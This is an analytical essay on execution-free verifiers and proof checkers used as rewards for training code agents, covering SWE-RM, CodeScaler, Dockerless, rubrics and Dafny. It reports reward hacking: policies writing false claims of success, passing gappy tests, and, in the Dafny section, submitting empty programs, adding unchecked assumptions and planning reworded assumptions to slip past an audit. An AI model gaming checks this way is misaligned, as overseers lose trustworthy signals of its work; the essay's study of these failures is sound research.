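SWE-RM and CodeScaler judge code without running it, but both were trained using test results. Shum and colleagues needed working environments to label the rollouts for SWE-RM. Before training CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues had to complete a training run with test-based rewards, the procedure their verifier is meant to replace. Both verifiers still depend on running code, but at an earlier stage. This is useful if one verifier can then serve many tasks that have no tests, and Zhu and colleagues later trained a policy partly on 20,000 such problems.

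Text similarity is the only method here that never requires running tests. Developers have already written the reference patches, and Wei and colleagues had about 11 million pull requests to select from. No set of repositories with working environments is nearly that large. However, the reward cannot distinguish a correct fix that differs from the reference patch from a wrong one.

SWE-RM also inherits gaps in the tests. If its training labels are based only on the fail-to-pass tests, a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks an existing feature counts as a good example.

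Machine-written tests for contest problems also have gaps. Zhu and colleagues describe a problem from the synthetic dataset rStarCoder in which a program must count the ways to arrange a flowerbed, for values of n up to 30. The tests stop at n = 9, so a program that tries every arrangement passes them all, although it would be far too slow for larger values.

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of CodeScaler and found that the version with worse tests led to a weaker policy, which fits this concern. The worse tests came from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests that check them. KodCode requires the tests to reach every branch of the solution, but a test can reach a branch without trying the input that breaks it. If GPT-4o misread a problem, its solution and tests could also share the same mistake.

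### What each verifier can see

| Verifier | Reads | Does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (Wei and colleagues) | Candidate patch, reference patch | Issue, rest of the repository, tests |
| SWE-RM (Shum and colleagues) | Log of the rollout including the issue, candidate patch | Reference patch, files the policy never opened, the tests that decide the label |
| CodeScaler (Zhu and colleagues) | Problem statement, program | Tests, the policy's reasoning |

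The log gives SWE-RM some evidence about the repository, since it contains the files the policy opened. It also contains the results of any tests the policy ran. SWE-RM is execution-free in that it runs nothing itself, but its input can include the output of code that the policy ran. Much of that output would be missing if the policy worked in a bare image without the project's dependencies, as it does in Zeng and colleagues' method, so SWE-RM's AUC could well be lower there.

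The log also includes the policy's comments on its own work. In the example prompt that Shum and colleagues print, the policy writes "Let's ignore the existing error and focus on our specific issue". That rollout is labelled NO, and a remark like this may help the verifier spot a failure. But a policy can write that it has found the root cause and that everything now works, whether or not this is true. In a fixed set of rollouts, such claims may be a fairly good sign of success. During training, the policy could learn to make them more often because they take less effort than a correct fix. Shum and colleagues' AUCs do not show how much of the verifier's accuracy comes from the policy's comments rather than from the patch and the command output. Scoring the same rollouts with the comments removed would show this.

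CodeScaler avoids the problem by scoring only the extracted program. A policy could still put reassuring comments in the code, but it has much less room to influence the score with explanations.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) has the policy compare the logs of several of its own rollouts on the same task, and uses its preferences to refine the reward from the tests. The method needs no separate reward model, but it still needs the tests.

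A reference patch may help a verifier more than a log does. Zeng and colleagues gave general-purpose language models only the issue, the reference patch and the candidate patch. Without training for the task, these models had AUCs of 69.4 to 75.9 on the SWE-bench Verified rollouts, compared with 66.7 for the DeepSWE Verifier. Zeng and colleagues' own verifier reached 78.3 from the same three texts when they disabled its queries about the repository. The verifiers also differ in size and training, so the reference patch may not account for the whole gap. On the Multi-SWE-bench tasks, the general-purpose models scored only 58.5 to 63.9, about the same as the DeepSWE Verifier's 62.9.

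## Verifiers that explore the repository and argue from it

Some wrong patches look right until the reader checks what a name refers to in that particular file. One patch for the Django issue about two-digit years returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which is meant to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two. The patched file defines its own `format` function, so Python calls that instead of the built-in. The built-in would turn 476 into "0476", and the patch would correctly return "76". Django's `format` expects a date and raises an error when it tries to read the day of the month from the integer 476.

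Comparing this patch with one that works does not reveal the problem, because neither patch contains the definition of the second `format`. A verifier has to look for it in the rest of the file. Ugare and Chandra tried two prompts on this case. With an ordinary prompt, their verifier assumed `format` was the built-in and judged the two patches equivalent. With a prompt that required a reason for every step, an approach they call *semi-formal reasoning*, it searched for the definition, found it at line 340 and reached the right verdict.

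### A form for the verifier to fill in

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave the same, so Ugare and Chandra use a narrower definition. They call two patches equivalent if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test gives the same result with both. If one is the reference patch, which passes all the tests, an equivalent patch also passes them.

The prompt contains a form with five parts:

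1. Premises: which files each patch changes and how, and what behaviour the tests check.
2. Traces: for each new test, whether it passes with the first patch and why, whether it passes with the second and why, and whether the results match. Existing tests need a trace only if the patches could affect them differently.
3. Edge cases that the existing tests exercise.
4. A counterexample, meaning a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, or an argument that there is none.
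5. A conclusion that follows from the definition, then a yes or no.

In the Django case, the premises are that both patches rewrite the method that prints the year and that a new test checks a year before 1000. The trace of the first patch goes from `format` to the function at line 340, which wraps the number 476 as if it were a date and then tries to read its day. The trace of the second patch ends in "76". The test `test_year_before_1000` therefore fails with the first patch and passes with the second, and this counterexample decides the verdict.

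Ugare and Chandra's transcript for this case has sections on method definitions and Django's semantics that their published template lacks. They may have used another version of the prompt, so it is hard to tell which instruction led the verifier to look up `format`.

The third part of the form limits the verifier to edge cases that the tests exercise, so a verifier that follows it will repeat the tests' mistakes. The SymPy patch that lets through points with imaginary coordinates passes its tests, so the right answer for it under this definition would be "equivalent". A good Pylint patch without a function named `get_annotation` would have to be judged "not equivalent".

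### The experiment on hard pairs

Ugare and Chandra first tested the template on 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same SWE-bench Verified tasks. Because most random pairs are easy to tell apart, the researchers looked for pairs of similar patches with different test results, and added pairs in which both patches pass. The verifier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could read the new tests and the whole repository. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

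| | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Right on equivalent pairs | 78 of 100 (78.0%) | 93 of 100 (93.0%) |
| Right on non-equivalent pairs | 55 of 70 (78.6%) | 58 of 70 (82.9%) |
| Right overall | 133 of 170 (78.2%) | 151 of 170 (88.8%) |
| Average steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

Using the template took 2.8 times as many steps and roughly halved the number of errors, but most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs, where errors fell from 22 to 7. On non-equivalent pairs, errors fell from 15 to 12, and a difference of three pairs in 70 could easily be chance. If one patch in each pair were the reference patch, the false negative rate would have dropped from 22% to 7% and the false positive rate from 21% to 17%.

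The 17% false positive rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 28%. It is probably also higher than the rate on ordinary patches, because Ugare and Chandra chose non-equivalent pairs that look misleadingly similar. Their patch experiments provide no other false positive rate.

### What the 93% measures

The second experiment is closer to how a training reward would work. Ugare and Chandra randomly sampled 100 patches that passed the tests and 100 that failed, all from one agent program, live-swe-agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They had the verifier compare each patch with the reference patch.

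| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploration with an ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Text similarity reached 73%, but only with a threshold of 0.4, which Ugare and Chandra chose because it worked best on these same patches.

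Opus 4.5 was no more accurate when it could search the repository (87.0% of patches judged correctly) than when it simply received the changed files (87.5%). Adding the template to repository search raised accuracy by six points. The template also nearly doubled the number of steps, from 19.7 to 37.8, so part of its effect may be that the verifier looked at more code. Ugare and Chandra did not try the template in a single call on these patches, which would have helped to separate the effect of the template itself from that of looking at more code.

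The gain from 87.0% to 93.0% is a net 12 more patches judged correctly. The template could have achieved this by correcting 12 mistakes and introducing none, which would be unlikely by chance, or by correcting 30 and introducing 18, which chance could plausibly explain. Ugare and Chandra don't report these counts, but Sonnet 4.5's similar gain makes a real effect more likely.

With 200 patches, the 95% interval for the 93% figure runs from about 89% to 96%. This range accounts only for chance in which of this one agent's patches were sampled.

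The figure also doesn't determine the false positive rate, because Ugare and Chandra do not say how many of the verifier's 14 mistakes were wrong patches that it accepted. The rate could be anywhere from 0% to 14%. If the mistakes split in the same proportion as on the hard pairs, about ten would be accepted wrong patches and four would be rejected correct ones, for a false positive rate of about 10% and a false negative rate of about 4%.

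The verifier also had the reference patch and the fail-to-pass tests. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that needing visible tests restricts the method, and they announce an extension to cases without them. However, the agent still gets a failing test in the experiment that follows, on finding buggy lines in Java projects. Their closest result to one without tests is the 86.0% from a single call, whose prompt they describe as just the problem statement and the patches.

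These requirements suit the many pull requests that contain both a fix and new tests but belong to repositories that are no longer easy to build. A verifier can read those tests without running them. The 93% figure does not apply to pull requests without tests.

SWE-bench tasks may also appear in the models' training data. Ugare and Chandra argue that this affects every prompt equally, so the comparison between prompts remains valid. But it could still inflate the 93% figure, on which their claim about reliability depends.

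Ugare and Chandra also tested versions of the template on two other tasks, where it helped Opus 4.5 more than Sonnet 4.5. On 90 Java bugs, the agent had five guesses to cover all the lines that needed changing. The template raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 43.3% to 47.8%, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how existing code behaves, Opus 4.5 improved from 78.3% to 87.0% and Sonnet 4.5 from 84.2% to 84.8%. They describe the improvement as consistent, but outside patch comparison, only Opus 4.5 improved consistently.

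They expect their verifier to be much cheaper than setting up environments but give no prices or times. At 37.8 steps per rollout, a frontier model would need about 290,000 steps to judge 7,680 rollouts, the number that Zeng and colleagues timed in their training runs.

### Whether the argument is a certificate

Ugare and Chandra describe the completed form as a certificate. In computer science, a certificate is evidence that others can check without repeating the search that produced it. For example, the factors 53 and 61 are a certificate that 3,233 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them. The completed form is ordinary prose, and Ugare and Chandra scored only the final yes or no in these experiments, without checking the form itself. They acknowledge that a verifier may reach that answer through faulty reasoning. They expect people to find the forms easier to check than full logs,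 but concede that the forms "lack the automated checkability of fully formal approaches".

They also write that, with the template, "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own list of errors contradicts this. In some of the 14 mistakes, the verifier assumed how a function behaves without tracing it, despite the instructions. In others, it guessed what a third-party library does from the names of its functions, because the library's source code was not available. It also sometimes noticed a real difference between two patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

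The library errors may be the easiest to reduce, because unpacking a Python library's source code next to the repository does not require a working environment. Compiled libraries would be harder.

A completed form can also make a wrong answer look well supported. One of the code questions was whether a program needs to check that a build directory exists. The agent traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. This was wrong because another part of the program, which the agent had overlooked, already handles the missing directory. The answer scored 57%.

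An "equivalent" verdict is also harder to check than a "not equivalent" one. A reader can check "not equivalent" by tracing the one test that should fail. But "equivalent" is a claim about every test, of which a typical SWE-bench task has dozens, and one missed path is enough to make it false. This may be why the template helped so little on non-equivalent pairs, where the typical error was to miss the difference. In training, the policy earns its reward from the "equivalent" verdict.

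*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a later system and makes a more modest claim for it. An agent has a language model predict what two programs would do on particular inputs. Fixed rules then sort the predictions into evidence that the programs match, evidence that they differ, and reasons to abstain. The paper acknowledges that finitely many predictions cannot prove two programs equivalent for all inputs. Abstaining could help training, because the algorithm could leave a doubtful rollout out of the group instead of risking a wrong reward. But if the agent mostly abstained on unusual solutions, the policy would learn little from them.

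### Dockerless

Dockerless, the verifier of Zeng and colleagues, also reads the issue, the reference patch and the candidate patch, but it splits the work into three roles, all filled by one fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B model. The model first reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. These may be about where a fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests or assertions would show that a fix works, or what else might break. Then, for each question, the model acts as a sub-agent that searches the repository with commands such as `grep` and returns an answer with file names and line numbers. Finally, the model reads the answers with the issue and both patches and gives a verdict of 0 or 1, which becomes a score as described earlier.

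Only the judge sees the candidate patch. The prompts for the questions and the searches include just the issue and the reference patch, so the sub-agents can find out what a good fix has to do but can't follow up a suspicious line in the candidate. In the Django case, if only the candidate patch calls `format`, no sub-agent would have a reason to look it up, and the judge would learn of Django's own `format` only if a search happened to turn it up.

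With this division, the questions and answers also don't depend on the candidate patch, so one set could be used for all eight rollouts of a group. Zeng and colleagues instead seem to create a new set for each patch.

The training examples came from a larger model, GLM-5, which went through the same three stages. Zeng and colleagues discarded attempts whose verdict disagreed with the tests, a procedure called rejection sampling. They also dropped searches with fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns, and allowed at most four wrong patches for every correct one. The small model then learned to reproduce the remaining questions, searches and verdicts word for word.

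Zeng and colleagues say that this teaches the verifier to reason its way to a verdict and keeps it from learning from lucky matches. But the filter checks only whether the verdict matches the test result. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is often right, so an attempt that reaches the right verdict from poor evidence stays in the training data.

The AUC was measured on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench. Half the patches in each set were correct, and none of the tasks were in the verifier's training data.

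| Verifier | Reference patch? | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | yes | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 | yes | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | yes | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | no | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | no | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | no | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenHands Critic | no | 48.6 | 52.2 |

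Dockerless leads on both sets, and its margin over the general-purpose models is wider on Multi-SWE-bench. It still ranks the wrong patch above the correct one in 19% of pairs on the first set and 28% on the second.

The comparison with general-purpose models probably favors Dockerless slightly. Zeng and colleagues asked those models for a yes or no, whereas Dockerless returns a graded score. Yes-or-no answers can't rank two patches that both receive a yes, and the AUC counts such a tie as half a correct ranking.

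The 93% may partly reflect an easier set of patches. GPT-5.4 judged 76% of Zeng and colleagues' patches correctly, if they computed the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts, because that AUC equals accuracy when half the patches are correct. Opus 4.5, apparently given the same three texts, judged 86% of Ugare and Chandra's patches correctly in a single call. The models and prompts differ, but so do the patches, since Ugare and Chandra's came from one agent while Zeng and colleagues' came from several models in two agent programs.

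### How much exploring adds

Zeng and colleagues attribute their verifier's lead to exploration combined with training, but their test suggests that exploration contributes less than training. On the SWE-bench Verified patches, the AUC was 78.3 with no questions, 81.0 with four, 79.6 with six and 80.3 with eight, so searching the repository adds at most 2.7 points. With 250 correct and 250 wrong patches, the 95% interval around an AUC of 81.0 is roughly 77 to 85. The comparison between settings is more precise than this interval implies because it uses the same patches. Even so, the AUC fluctuated by about half the gain, falling from four questions to six and partly recovering at eight.

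Zeng and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of questions on these same patches, which gives the best setting a slight advantage. The model had also learned to judge with answers, so it may score lower than it could without them. A model trained to judge without answers might score above 78.3.

By contrast, the same model without searching was already 5.1 points ahead of GLM-5, its much larger teacher model. Some of that lead comes from its graded scores. The rest presumably comes from training on verdicts that agree with test results, which teaches the verifier what kind of code tends to pass tests.

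### Checklists written without a reference patch

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Scale AI that needs neither a reference patch nor the new tests. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the issue, explores the repository and writes a rubric, a checklist for judging any patch for that issue. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met.

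The items cover four topics. They check whether the patch changes the right code and no more than it must, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it leaves tests and unrelated code alone, and whether it will behave properly at run time. Each item has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the score is

score = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

The agent that writes the rubric has a shell in the task's working environment and could run code there, so only the scoring is certain to be done without execution. In a repository that nobody can build, the agent would have to write the rubric just by reading the code.

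Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by having two policies attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 16 times and submitting the patch with the highest score.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a patch that an agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By asking GPT-5 whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
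| By rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the official tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing solutions with the rubrics achieves 56% to 63% of the improvement that perfect selection would make over random choice. The rubrics also beat running tests written by the same model, so executing code doesn't guarantee a better verdict when the tests are poor. Exploration again adds only a little, since the share of tasks solved fell by 4.0 points for the first policy and 1.4 for the second when Sonnet 4.5 wrote its rubrics from the issue alone.

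The model that writes the rubric matters more. The second policy solves about 54% of tasks with rubrics from the strongest models and about 43% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, which is barely better than choosing at random.

On patches from the first policy, Qwen3-32B, the rubric scores have an AUC of 0.886. Dockerless, which had a reference patch, has a lower AUC of 0.810, but on different patches. Qwen3-32B fails more than three times out of four, and many of its failures are probably obvious. Raghavendra and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.722, which means that about 28% of the patches the rubric accepts are wrong, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Random scores would give an area of about 0.226.

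Rubrics can catch faults that tests miss. In one matplotlib task, saving a figure that contains a smaller inset plot crashes the program. Qwen3-32B's patch avoids the crash by reporting that the inset has zero size. The tests pass, but the saved figure no longer leaves room for the inset. The patch violates the rubric's item on keeping the inset's position and size.

But the same rubric also requires the fix to set a particular attribute in a particular method and forbids changes to the parent class. A rubric for a Django task even limits the changes to lines 1218 to 1230 of one file. A correct patch that solves either problem elsewhere would lose points, for much the same reason that over-specific tests reject good patches.

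Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine a sample of 100 tasks to see how often each of these happens. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed rubric items useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too specific or wrong. A human check would be more convincing, since GPT-5 had also graded the patches. The reference patches, which are the developers' own fixes, average only 0.82 with Sonnet 4.5's rubrics.

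The method is cheap because it uses one rubric for every rollout on a task. Writing the rubric costs about $0.25 and grading each patch costs about $0.003, so a group of eight rollouts would cost about $0.27. The grading is also repeatable, since GPT-5 changed its answer on only 2 of 100 items when it graded each one five times. But if a rubric contains a wrong requirement, the same good patch will be penalised every time.

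Raghavendra and colleagues leave training a policy on these scores to later work. They list reward hacking and the policy's changing behaviour among the difficulties.

### Newer judges and stronger agents

No one appears to have published a repeat of Ugare and Chandra's experiment with models released later in 2026. The closest study is *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which tested simpler judges that saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch. The judges were three models, a mix of newer and older ones (GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini), and they assessed patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from 35 public submissions that used the same agent program, mostly with different models.

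Li found that the judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even when he compared agents on the same tasks. When he repeated the analysis with eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed patches averaged 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). The judges also became worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones as the agents improved.

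There are two likely explanations. A strong agent's failures may be closer to a correct fix and so harder to spot, or more of them may be correct patches that a faulty test rejected. Li treats the test results as the standard, and human review of the patches is still pending.

A false positive rate measured on one agent's patches may not hold for another agent's, or for the same agent's after more training. Li tried to correct for the judges' mistakes using error rates measured on an agent's previous version, but this raised the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li's judges had no reference patch and could not explore the repository, so the verifiers of Ugare and Chandra and of Zeng and colleagues may be less sensitive to the agent's skill. Neither group reports accuracy separately for weak and strong agents.

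Li's study gives less reason to worry that agents' own claims mislead the judges. He randomly added an agent's closing message to what the judges saw. He expected confident messages to make them accept more failed patches, but found no such effect. However, he did not train any agent on the judges' verdicts, and such training could encourage more persuasive messages.

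## Proof checkers and program analysis as the source of reward

A proof checker can guarantee that a patch works without the code being run, but somebody first has to state in a formal language what the code should do. A language model's acceptance of a patch provides no such guarantee, however detailed its reasoning.

### What a proof checker proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker takes the code, a *specification* of what the code must guarantee, and *annotations* that help with the proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* with a search through a list. In the version below, the method returns the first position of a target number, or the length of the list if the number is missing.

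```
method IndexOf(list: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= list.Length
  ensures pos < list.Length ==> list[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> list[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < list.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= list.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> list[j] != target
  {
    if list[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
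  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. They require that the result is between 0 and the length of the list, that the target is at that position if the result is less than the length, and that the target is at no earlier position. The `invariant` lines are annotations for facts that hold at the start of every loop iteration.

Dafny turns all this into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. For a loop, it has to prove that the invariants hold before the first round, that every round preserves them, and that they imply the specification once the loop ends (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Here the second invariant holds at the start because no position comes before 0. The loop moves on only if the current number differs from the target, so the invariant still holds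 one position later. When the method finishes, it has either found the target or reached the end of a list that doesn't contain it. Dafny also proves that the loop ends and never reads outside the list.

None of these steps depends on the list's length or contents, so the proof covers every list. If a specification includes preconditions, the proof covers only inputs that meet them.

### Useless code with a valid proof

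Suppose the programmer forgets the third `ensures` line. The whole body can then shrink to one statement:

`pos := list.Length;`

This code reports every number as missing, and Dafny correctly accepts it because it meets the specification. The result is within the allowed range, and the second `ensures` line applies only to results below the length of the list, which this code never returns. With the third line restored, Dafny rejects the code, since the list may contain the target.

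A proof checker has a false positive rate of zero against the specification, unless the checker itself has a bug. It can still accept code that doesn't do what the programmer wanted, and how often it does so depends on how much the specification leaves out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits both proof checkers and language models. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as returning the right position for every list, unless all programs have that property or none do.

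The theorem allows for a checker that is right whenever it accepts a program but sometimes rejects correct code or gives no answer. It also allows particular programs to be proved correct. It sets no minimum error rate on the programs that people or models actually write, so a verifier with 93% or even 99% accuracy on real patches would not contradict it. Test runs avoid the problem by checking a finite number of inputs within a time limit.

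Dafny can reject correct code. In one rollout shown by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, the policy had to annotate a correct method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Its second attempt had invariants that imply the specification, but Dafny rejected it because the solver failed to prove that the first *n* elements of an *n*-element array are the whole array. Dafny accepted the program after the policy added a line stating this. The false negative rate therefore depends partly on how well the policy writes proofs. It also depends on the time limit, since Ma, Zhang and colleagues count a check as failed if Dafny takes more than 30 seconds.

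### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a proof checker to compute the reward during training, whereas most systems that combine language models with proof checkers use the checker only after training. The policy receives a specification and writes both the code and the annotations. It has up to 20 turns to submit programs and read the checker's error messages, and its best submission counts. For the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GRPO compares eight rollouts per task.

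A reward of 1 for a full proof and 0 for anything else would teach nothing when all eight rollouts fail, so the reward includes partial credit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues sort the obligations into categories and, for each category, take the share that the checker does not report as failed. The partial credit Ω is a weighted average of these shares. When the policy writes the code as well as the proof, promises about the result have a weight of 1, preconditions and memory safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. The number of obligations comes from the original task, so the policy gains nothing by adding easy ones. The score of a submission is

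score = Ω + 2 (if the whole proof is valid) − 1 (if the specification has changed) − 3 (if the program assumes something it should prove)

A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A rollout without a submission scores −1.5.

Partial credit does not guarantee that a program is correct. In the search example, the useless one-line body keeps two of the three promises, so it would score 0.67 if those three were the only obligations. If the other seven rollouts scored 0, its advantage would be +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct program in the group. The bonus corrects this when another rollout succeeds. If one of the other seven scored 3, the useless program's advantage would fall to +0.21, and the correct program's would be +2.58.

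A policy could perhaps also raise its partial credit by asserting a step it cannot prove, though it would not get the bonus. On its third attempt at the array task, the policy earned the full partial credit of 1 although Dafny could not prove a line the policy had added. Dafny assumes such a line holds for the rest of the method even when it has not proved it, so it could then prove the later obligations.

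### Why an audit overrules the checker

A policy can also change the specification or tell Dafny to assume the result. In the DafnyBench runs, an audit compared each submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and searched the program for constructs that make the checker accept a statement without proof. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed this audit, depending on model size.

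Ma, Zhang and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. In one, the policy had to annotate a method that removes odd numbers from a list, but it submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6.

The other task was impossible because it required a whole number whose square lies strictly between *x* and *y* whenever *y* is more than 2 above *x*, and no square lies strictly between 4 and 8. After working this out, the policy added an unchecked assumption. Dafny accepted the program, but the audit reduced its score to −3. On its next turn, the policy reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

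Comparing specifications is the stronger half of the audit because the original specification is known. Searching for forbidden constructs works only if the list covers all of them for that language, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In runs with the largest model, audit failures on DafnyBench fell to almost zero, but that count excludes any tricks the audit misses.

### Results on held-out tasks

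DafnyBench is a collection of mostly small, human-written Dafny programs. Their specifications have a median length of 16 lines. The table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the largest model's final program passed both the checker and the audit.

| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
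| Partial credit, bonus and penalties | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On the second task, the model trained with the full reward produced 116 valid programs out of 124, compared with 88 for the model trained with the reward of 1 or 0. Partial credit plausibly explains the difference, but the full reward also punishes cheating, which the simpler reward treats like any other failure. For every trained model, Ma, Zhang and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on these same held-out tasks, which makes the figures somewhat too high.

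The 93.5% also includes help from a second model, trained only to write annotations, which rewrites the annotations in each submission. The better of the two versions counts. Without the second model, the policy reached 88.7%.

The other benchmark, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), contains formal versions of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training raised the share of valid programs from 56.3% to 100%, but these figures need more caution. Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe a held-out set of 109 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%, or the 87.5% they report without the second model. Both percentages fit a set whose size is a multiple of 16, so the 100% may come from fewer than 109 tasks.

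This also doesn't mean that the policy fixed every repository, because for this benchmark it writes a small program that models the fix. The program is in a statically typed form of Python that the checker, Nagini, can verify. In a further experiment the policy also had to write the real patch, and the share of patches that passed the project's tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5% (65 to 79 of 109). Tests supplied the reward for those patches, so the experiment doesn't show what proofs alone would achieve.

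### Why repositories lack specifications

An ordinary repository has tests and comments but no formal statement of what its functions must do, and writing one is slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs, or more than four hours per program. Real fixes need much longer specifications than such programs. The median specification in SWE-Proof has 117 lines, while the average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 14 lines of code.

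Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave language models the reference patch and the tests and had them write these specifications. In one task, the axes of a matplotlib histogram cut off part of the plot, and the specification requires the tightest box that contains every point. The fix calls an existing function that returns the points. Proving that function correct would mean proving everything it calls, so the specification instead includes an assumption, called an *axiom*, about what the function returns. They tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They also required that the fixed code pass the checker and the old code fail.

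This process needs a solved task and a working environment, but an execution-free reward is supposed to work without them. The proof also applies to the model of the fix, not the Python patch itself. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested whether the two behave alike on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task and had language models look for differences, but they acknowledge that these checks are not a proof.

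Models write much worse specifications without the solution. When Claude Opus 4.8 had only the issue and the repository, just 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other language models. The usual fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour, as in the search example with its missing line. Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks unaided, no more on average when it wrote its own specification, and 95.1% when it received the correct one. Part of that gain may come from extra information, because the correct specifications were written to match the hidden tests, which sometimes check things that are not in the issue.

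Results on smaller programs are mixed. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports a success rate of 89.7% on its main dataset with one model and 75.7% with another. But *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that frontier models often fail to write faithful specifications for contest problems they can solve. Reference specifications can be faulty too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI agents audited a benchmark for the proof language Lean and flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications at least once.

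Several groups are therefore working on ways to check the specification. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model judge whether the translation matches the request. Generating several specifications and taking the most common one is less safe, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tries to avoid these shared mistakes by having a model express the request in two different formal languages. *Verus-SpecGym* runs specifications against a contest's tests and against inputs that people wrote to break wrong solutions. The guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgement in *claimcheck* and the two-language method, and on tests in *Verus-SpecGym*.

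### Checking a model's reasoning by program analysis

A verifier that has a reference patch could check whether the candidate behaves the same way, without needing a written specification. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's answer to this kind of question. Satish Chandra, one of the co-authors, later wrote the semi-formal template paper with Ugare. Unlike that template, this system turns the model's reasoning into facts that a program can process.

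An agent reads two pieces of code and decides whether they are equivalent. A language model then lists facts about each piece, such as where a variable gets its value and which condition controls a statement. It also lists which variables in the two pieces correspond. Finally, the logic engine Soufflé applies fixed rules to these facts to check whether every relevant variable ends up with an equivalent value.

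Sistla and colleagues tried this on 20 pairs, of which 8 were equivalent and 12 were not. The agent alone wrongly accepted 6 of the 12 non-equivalent pairs (50%) and wrongly rejected 2 of the 8 equivalent pairs (25%). With the analysis added, the system accepted none of the non-equivalent pairs but rejected 5 of the equivalent ones (62.5%).

The zero is weak evidence because Sistla and colleagues picked the pairs by hand, and all 12 pairs that differ were among 15 they had chosen because the analysis could represent them fully. They reported the same 20 queries at a workshop in June 2026.

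The rules can also reject equivalent code because it is written differently. In one pair, the agent wrongly assumed that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` were exact opposites, as their names suggest. The analysis rejected the pair, but only because it treats functions with different names as different, so it would have rejected true opposites as well. It also failed to match a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` statements. If the analysis were used as a reward, it would reject many correct patches that differ in style from the reference patch.

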